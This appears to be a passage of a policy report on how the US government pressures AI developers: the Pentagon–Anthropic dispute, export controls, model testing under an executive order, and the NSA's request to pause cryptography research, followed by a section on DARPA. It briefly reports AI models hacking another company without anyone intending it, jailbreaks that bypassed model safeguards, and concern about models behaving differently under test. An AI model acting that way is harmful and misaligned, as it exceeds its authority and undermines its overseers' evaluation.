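It is much less clear whether the Act could force a company to change its model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. If it wants the same model without the contract's limits on use, it can say that it is ordering an existing product on different terms, and the company can reply that a model without those limits is a product it has never sold. A demand to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests looks much more like an order for something new, which the Act doesn't clearly authorise.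 (Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, and Lawfare now lists him as a member of its staff.) There are few precedents, and the law firm Jones Walker points out that the related power to allocate materials and services has been largely untested since the Korean War. The Act may also lapse soon. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that it was due to expire in December.

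Export controls can apply to a company whether or not it sells to the government. They cover goods, software and technical knowledge that go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and the Commerce Department can impose them on a single firm by private letter. Schneider (2026) says in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday in June and was offline by Friday because of such a letter. Worry about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently prompted it. The letter restricted only foreign access, but *The Captured Exception*, an essay on the episode, says that the models went offline worldwide. A company that can't quickly separate foreign users from American ones may have to cut off both. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review, although a company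 can still challenge them on constitutional grounds.

Secrecy orders on inventions are narrower. If a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, but may go to prison for deliberately disclosing the invention. Cryptographers received these orders in the 1970s. The orders don't cover an AI developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets, because it never files the patent application that would trigger one.

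The government's power to classify research has a similar gap. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That includes work a company does for the Pentagon, but not research it pays for itself and does on its own premises. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the law treats as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it hasn't.

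A company needs security clearances to do classified work. The government checks the firm and the staff who need access, and it can demand changes if foreigners have too much influence over the owners or the board. It can also withdraw a clearance, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. A company can avoid these controls by giving up classified contracts. That is harder if officials make clearances compulsory for researchers who do no government work, which Cheng and Katzke list among the more forceful measures.

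The U.S. government usually needs a company's agreement to acquire an equity stake, because the Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes. Companies agree when they need money or government permission. In 2025, for example, the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, with a veto over certain decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. Such a veto can give the state more control than the 5% stake OpenAI has offered, although it covers only the decisions named in the agreement.

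Emergency powers give the President only limited control over a private AI developer. If he declares an emergency over a foreign threat, a 1977 law allows him to block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could stop a foreign investment or a sale to a foreign customer, but not ordinary research inside an American company. A President who goes beyond what Congress has authorised risks losing in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A bill from July 2026 would fill part of the gap by letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company without anyone intending it. The President has said that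 existing law is enough, while experts told Phillips that nobody has tested these older powers on frontier models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use two of these levers against Anthropic in a single meeting. Anthropic had been a willing supplier. Judge Lin's order records that defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could do things with Claude that the public could not, including offensive cyber operations, but the terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the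 limits by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

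Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

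Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military from having "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began blocking Claude the same day. The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork on 3 March, after Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memorandum that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Hegseth never used the DPA.

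After the designation, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, whereas the Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. A company that can easily afford to lose a government contract may therefore still be vulnerable to a ban that frightens its other customers.

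### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop all business with the company, and that the designation went beyond section 3252. Anthropic lost one important claim because it hadn't shown that the President clearly exceeded his authority by telling agencies to stop using its products. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else.

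The case in Washington concerned the 2018 law. In April, the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

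The courts disagreed most about whether a supplier's refusal gives the government reason to distrust that supplier. By the time of Judge Lin's ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Judge Lin saw no evidence for this beyond the public quarrel. She noted that the military tests each version before using it, and that Anthropic had offered to help the military change suppliers. Katsas thought the refusal gave the Pentagon enough reason to worry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

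That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing and the government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. The claim of urgency fits poorly with a plan to keep using Claude for up to six months. But the military couldn't immediately replace a system it depended on, and judges usually defer to it in wartime.

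For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. After the California ruling, Michael insisted in a post that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Hegseth's wider order, against all commercial dealings with the company, remains unlawful under Judge Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the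 executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What early cooperation bought

Anthropic's case weakens the argument that working with the military early will earn a company lasting influence. The two limits had been part of its terms for two years, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for classified work while they were in force, but this didn't bind a later Secretary who wanted different terms. Cooperation also made Anthropic easier to hurt, since a ban on a company's products does little damage if the military and its contractors don't use them.

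But the episode also shows that it is hard to control a company by punishing it. The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude. By April, officials elsewhere in the government were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy it. A company whose product agencies badly want can refuse one agency's demand and still sell to others. A weaker company might have given in before the deadline.

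OpenAI instead announced an agreement for classified work late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions about it on X the next day, as reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He said OpenAI was comfortable citing existing laws, while Anthropic wanted specific prohibitions in the contract and perhaps more control over operations. If he was right, the disagreement was more about who decides than about what the military should do. He also said the Pentagon had made no threats, explicit or implicit, and that he had moved quickly partly to calm the dispute.

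Asked whether the government might nationalise OpenAI or other AI development, Altman said he didn't know and had thought about it, "but it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He also called a close partnership between governments and the companies building AI "super important". He was more concerned about measures short of nationalisation. He accepted that a future legal dispute could expose OpenAI to the same designation as Anthropic, and called Anthropic's treatment "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

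Altman's company had just signed with the Pentagon, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the government intended, but better evidence of how a threat against one company affects its rivals. Within days he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and said that OpenAI was adding terms to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026)). So OpenAI could still negotiate its own limits, at least while the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude.

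### Control by phone call

Most pressure on companies is probably quieter than this. An official asks a developer to delay a release, share a model or drop a customer, and the developer agrees because it knows the government could use its other powers against it. The request therefore needs no legal authority of its own.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) shows how little process there can be at the top of government. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch the President sign an order on voluntary model testing. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the President that morning to pass on a worry that voluntary review might become a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that government would stay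 involved in AI without the order, but officials would get access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case.

Frazier and Rozenshtein hoped that a settled procedure would reduce this kind of improvisation. The President signed the order on 2 June, with a clause stating that it created no mandatory licensing. About ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its private letter. *The Captured Exception* describes this as a state that declined to govern the technology by general rule and then governed one company "by hand". This doesn't quite refute Frazier and Rozenshtein, because the testing framework didn't exist yet, but it shows that a formal voluntary process doesn't stop officials from using other powers when they are in a hurry.

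Informal control is difficult to challenge in court. Judges usually review a final decision and the recorded reasons for it, and a phone call may produce neither. The company is best placed to sue, but a company that has complied to avoid trouble rarely wants to. Outsiders must also show that the government caused their harm. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, but the Supreme Court rejected their suit because they couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was to blame. Customers who lost access to an AI model after a private request would have a similar difficulty.

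In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against businesses to suppress speech they dislike. Judge Lin relied on that case, but Anthropic could prove its claim largely because Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment and explained their motives on social media. If Hegseth had quietly asked the large contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic might have suffered similar commercial damage and had much less evidence.

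The lack of a record also makes it hard to measure how much control the state already has. OpenAI closed its deal on the day the government carried out its threat against a competitor. Altman's statement that OpenAI faced no threats may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell how much the action against the competitor influenced the terms.

Informal control has drawbacks for officials too. A private understanding doesn't bind the next official, and it gives agencies no settled procedure to follow in an emergency. Informal contact can also influence the government's own decisions. Sacks's call delayed a government order, and Jassy's call apparently helped bring about a restriction on Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. When policy depends on who reaches the President or a department first, a well-connected executive may have more say over a rival's model than the agency responsible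 for testing it.

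## What has government involvement looked like since 2025?

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order creating it, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents that can plan experiments and run automated laboratories. Trump gave officials 60 days to list at least 20 research problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show that the system could work on one of them.

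Despite comparisons to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission isn't much like the government AGI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and kept what it made. For the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda usually express an intention to work together and commit neither side to much. The department got frontier models for its scientists and a closer view of what those models can do, but no say in what the companies train or release. The companies got hard problems to work on and perhaps access to scientific data that nobody outside government holds.

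### Executive Order 14409

The Genesis Mission treated AI as a tool for scientists. By the spring of 2026, officials had started to treat the models themselves as a security problem, largely because of how well they could hack. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on model testing, which he had pulled in May hours before its planned signing.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cyber defence agency) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process and isn't among the offices the director must consult about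 the threshold.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. A May draft set the period at 90 days. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so officials could have access for more than 30 days before public release.

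Thirty days is enough to run existing tests and to start repairing government systems that the model can break into. That is a short time to answer questions that need new experiments, such as whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. But a 90-day wait could have put a developer behind its rivals, since competing developers often release new models within a few months of each other.

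The order gave agencies a threshold that they set themselves, a secret set of tests, and regular early access to models. Developers can still decline to take part, and those that do take part can release a model whatever the tests show. Under the order, nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, so an agency can't base a licence requirement on the testing provisions. It can still use a power from another law, as the Commerce Department soon did with its export-control letter to Anthropic. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked from a government test would have to sue under another law.

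Other parts of the order aim to get powerful models to defenders. CISA is to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Companies join voluntarily. So when the NSA's director designates a model as covered, that marks it as both a possible danger and something the government wants its own people to have.

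Trump also issued a national security memorandum on AI in June. Such a memorandum can't by itself impose duties on private companies, but it instructs agencies and can change what they buy and ask for. The government had already planned classified testing in October 2024, when a memorandum from President Biden told the NSA to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities and gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear risks. That memorandum also made CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. The new step in 2026 was to let the head of an intelligence agency make the most important technical judgement, which models deserve special attention.

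### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. An accord with the industry accompanied the order. Neither created a new legal duty for developers in general, because an executive order mainly directs the government's own staff and an accord depends on the companies that agree to it.

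The new term is confusing because writers in the AGI debate, like Seth Herd, use "superintelligence" for AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas American officials now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for models that companies already sell. An official who talks about SI may mean nothing more advanced than a current chatbot, so the change of name is weak evidence that the government expects AI to surpass people soon.

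In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office called recent advances the start of the most significant and rapid technological change since the Industrial Revolution. Researchers define "transformative AI" in nearly the same words. Ten years ago, few people outside a small group of AGI enthusiasts would have made this claim.

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of 6 December, VandeHei (2026) infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. A Director of National Intelligence can coordinate what agencies know and bring it to the President, but doesn't regulate private companies or license exports, so developers'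 legal duties stayed the same. The choice continued a shift that began in June, from the science and commerce departments towards the intelligence agencies, whose work is much less visible to outsiders.

### The cryptography episode

The clearest example of this shift concerns encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. The common RSA method relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. Someone who found a fast solution could read private messages or forge digital signatures. Large quantum computers could eventually solve these problems quickly, so NIST, the US standards agency, has published "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics. The NSA both breaks codes and protects communications, so it has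 an interest in defeating encryption and in strengthening it.

According to VandeHei, the administration and the leading developers had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei doesn't say who told him this.

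Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, later confirmed part of it on the record. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while its researchers were testing models it had not released. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

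Someone can find a weakness without having cracked anything. Cryptographers may call a method "broken" once someone finds an attack that needs less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still far too slow to use. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critical account, the security expert Soghoian (2026) mentions that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in some sense. Neither the companies nor the government had named any algorithm by 7 December.

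### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Everything known about the request comes from unnamed sources. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Its two sources said that Google had brought such research almost to a standstill in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

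These reports support each other, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming them when he told a podcast that encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and that the government was right to take on decisions about "who sees what when." The joint statement doesn't announce a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had little reason to include that argument if nobody had suggested slowing down.

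The government issued its public warning on 2 December. The NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, and the three offices disclosed in their joint statement that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle joined the three AI developers in supporting the move. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, and that all three developers welcomed it.

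The warning also caused a lot of confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote on 2 December that it wasn't clear whether the warning referred to that research. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the warning and the research were unrelated. Meanwhile, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

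The warning also implied a much faster schedule. A separate order that Trump had signed in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

### What the NSA gained

The NSA learned of serious mathematical weaknesses before the public did and helped decide how much the public would hear. If the unnamed sources are right, it also stopped a line of research at three leading AI companies without publishing an order. The companies had reported the weaknesses on their own initiative, and nobody has cited a law that required them to stop. But they made their choice only a few months after the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline, so a request from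 a security agency may not have felt optional.

The NSA may want firmer rules. Reuters' sources said it was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and a right to see significant findings first. The agency had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Officials often require clearances for sensitive government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A clearance rule would probably exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers, and one source said some might lose access to their own work.

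On 8 December the NSA responded in a statement to Axios, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services that target their models, research and people (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, presents the statement as rebutting the reports about a pause. But the sentences Lotz quotes don't mention any request, and an agency could ask companies to stop one kind of research while encouraging everything else. The statement therefore contradicts VandeHei's headline more clearly than it contradicts the New York Times or Reuters.

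Whether a pause was a good idea depends on whether it gave defenders enough time. One of Reuters' sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies can do the same research and nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the American work. A pause leaves less to steal, but it can't stop a Chinese company from making the discovery itself. A head start of a few months is also short, because replacing the affected encryption takes years.

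Soghoian also notes that nobody outside the classified world knows whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. A code-breaking agency may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw it can use. The NSA did warn the public, apparently faster than the companies expected, which counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. But it and the companies withheld the details that other experts would need to judge the danger for themselves.

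### Does the NSA already review unreleased models?

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, occasionally slows them, and has created something like a secret regulatory regime. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is accurate, the voluntary system in Executive Order 14409 has become much less voluntary in practice.

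Relying heavily on this claim would be unwise for now. VandeHei names no source, model or company, and "rejected" could mean that officials blocked a release, asked for stronger safeguards, or objected to a developer's choice of early partners. The last would fit the published order, under which the developer and the government are supposed to choose partners together. The NSA's denial is too general to settle the matter.

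There are reasons to take the claim seriously, though. The order gave the NSA a way to see models before release. The tests are classified, and the White House had not published the voluntary framework as of September, so a refusal could leave no public record. In June, officials also limited who could use Mythos 5. A company that wants government customers and fears export controls would have good reason to accept an informal "no" and keep quiet about it.

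VandeHei approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem, calling it smart and proactive. He also argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. This undersells CAISI, which has a record of testing models. But he is probably right about cryptography, because CAISI can't match the NSA's tens of thousands of staff and contractors or its decades of secret work on codes.

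### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain set up its institute for testing AI in 2023, before the United States had one, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with the companies, often before release, and has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, but said this was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. Britain's approach resembles the early American one, except that the institute publishes much of what it learns.

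The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess the model's dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, remove a model from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

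The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and it doesn't cover AI built only for military or national security purposes. The cryptography episode fell largely under the first exemption, because the weaknesses were found in tests of unreleased models. The companies' statement mentions reports to the US government but to no other. A government's formal power over a company is evidently a poor guide to how much it knows about the company's work. The EU could fine OpenAI heavily over a product, but the US government, which has no comparable statute, heard about the discovery first and helped decide what everyone else would be told.

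In China, private companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek do most of the leading work, and the state influences them in several ways. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must usually pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as safety, and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The state also provides money, including DeepSeek's first outside investment, and sets targets for the use of AI across the economy. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, even though the companies wanted them.

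Unlike American developers, Chinese developers must get government approval before they launch a public service. But China hasn't merged its developers into a single national project either. The state chooses the direction and controls some of the inputs, and the companies compete to build the models. This weakens a common argument that the United States needs a Manhattan Project because China already has one.

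### How the predictions have fared

The forecasts of 2013 and 2024 differed in what they expected governments to do, and in how long they thought it would take.

| Forecaster | When governments would act | In what form | The record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2013 | Perhaps years before AGI | Growing concern, with serious safety work in public and inside government | Early interest, but much of the US work is secret |
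| Wei Dai, 2013 | Too late to matter | A last-minute scramble to slow AI and control it | Untested for AI that escapes control |
| James Miller, 2013 | Once states saw the military value | A US–Chinese race | Racing language, but also an apparent pause |
| Seth Herd, 2024 | Before superintelligence | Some control, without nationalisation | Correct so far |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | By 2027 or 2028 | A government-led AGI project | No such project yet |
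| Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, 2024 | Gradually, as new dangers appeared | More and more levers, short of ownership | Many levers, used abruptly |

Herd came closest to predicting the form of government involvement, but his forecast was also the easiest to get right. He gave no date, and "some measure of control" describes almost any outcome between a research grant and a takeover. He also imagined officials demanding a say in every consequential decision. They have had a say in some, such as who could use Mythos 5 and perhaps who may study code-breaking, but the companies still decide what to train and how much to spend on it.

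Aschenbrenner made a riskier prediction and deserves some credit for it. Officials acted for roughly the reasons he expected, since hacking ability prompted the measures of June 2026 and fear of Chinese theft was reportedly part of the reason for the pause. So far, he has been wrong about what they would do next. They used tests, letters and private requests, which were quicker and cheaper than a national project. The small team that the NSA reportedly wants for cryptography comes closest to the secure site he described, but it would work only on that subject.

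Christiano's expectation of openness has held up less well than his expectation of early warning. The United States classifies its tests, and the cryptographic findings remain secret. His optimism depended on people learning from each problem before a harder one arrived, but researchers outside a few companies and agencies can't learn much from problems whose details they can't see.

The same episode somewhat supports Dai's worry about timing, although it had nothing to do with AI escaping control. The models improved faster than the companies expected, and within months officials were apparently asking for a pause while they hurried to replace encryption, a job previously scheduled to run until 2035. If a danger from AGI appeared as suddenly and took as long to fix, governments could run out of time even if they were paying close attention.

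In its statement of 8 December, the NSA promised that American companies can develop their technology "at full speed", which fits Miller's fear of a race with China. But if the reports are right, it had spent the autumn holding back three of those companies in a field where China might catch up. American officials were apparently willing to accept slower progress once the research threatened the secrecy of the government's own communications.

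## How do defence research agencies fund projects that will probably fail?

The NSA took an interest in AI once models became good at something it already cared about, but DARPA mostly funds technology that may never work. According to its recruitment page *What is a Program Manager?*, DARPA's staff operate in "realms where failure is probable, and success is revolutionary". A public body can sustain this spending only if most failures are cheap and someone notices them early.

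DARPA tries to do this by giving a lot of power to about a hundred temporary officials, called program managers. Each one designs research programmes, picks the teams to carry them out, and can stop their funding. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so it doesn't have to find new work for a permanent research staff when it ends a project.

### How an idea becomes a programme

Have Blue, the programme that produced the first stealth aircraft, went through most of the steps that DARPA programmes still follow. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta trace it to 1974, when American planners doubted that their aircraft could get past Soviet air defences. Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, suggested to Robert Moore of DARPA that someone should build a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. It would rely on its shape and coatings rather than on escort planes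 to jam the enemy's radar. Moore gave the problem to Ken Perko, a program manager who had recently come from the Air Force, where he had worked on hard-to-detect drones.

Perko took on someone else's idea, but program managers today usually arrive with their own. Applicants send DARPA a proposal for a new programme with their CV and spend much of the interview pitching it. Joshua Elliott, a program manager from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten the new recruit ends up running a modified version of the idea, or something else entirely. Most descriptions of the agency give a program manager's term as three to five years, but DARPA now offers two, with a possible extension to four.

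Perko asked the aircraft makers for ideas. Most offered slightly better versions of what they already had, but DARPA wanted to shrink an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of ten or more. The agency paid for small preliminary studies at three companies, and then for three larger ones. DARPA now calls this kind of small early award a seedling. It lasts six to nine months and should move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt", according to a guide for companies (DARPA, 2024). A seedling only has to show whether the least plausible part of the idea is plausible enough to justify spending more, so it doesn't have to produce a working device.

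To get a full programme approved, a program manager has to answer a list of questions known as the Heilmeier catechism. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote it, and the agency still uses it for every programme. The official wording is in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. In paraphrase, the eight questions are:

1. What do you want to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does that fall short?
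3. What is new about your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, halfway through and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Requiring tests is especially useful when a project is likely to fail, because the program manager has to say what would count as failure before anyone has spent much money or become attached to the idea. The catechism doesn't require an estimate of the probability of success, which at this stage would be little more than a guess.

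Only two levels of management have to approve a new DARPA programme: the head of the program manager's office and the agency's director, each with a deputy. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, contrasts this with bodies such as the US National Science Foundation, which rely on peer review by outside experts. A DARPA program manager has to persuade only a few technically trained superiors. According to Stephen Winchell, the current director, those superiors also ask whether a project is risky enough (Zoldi, in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*).

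Heilmeier refused to go ahead with the stealth aircraft without the Air Force's support. The Air Force was reluctant because it assumed that an aircraft shaped to avoid radar would fly badly, and because it wanted to protect the money for the fighter that became the F-16. The Pentagon's head of research eventually got its agreement by promising that the stealth programme would not take money from existing Air Force projects. The question of who would care was therefore a real obstacle, even for an idea that later changed air warfare.

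### Choosing teams and checking their work

Once DARPA has approved a programme, it invites outside teams to compete for the money. A university or company can also approach one of the agency's technical offices with its own idea. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for proposals from the office that handles computing, encourages applicants to talk to a program manager before writing anything. Applicants then submit a short summary, and only those whose summaries interest the agency may send a full proposal. The office won't consider research that would mainly produce gradual improvements. Winners may get a contract, a grant or one of several more flexible agreements.

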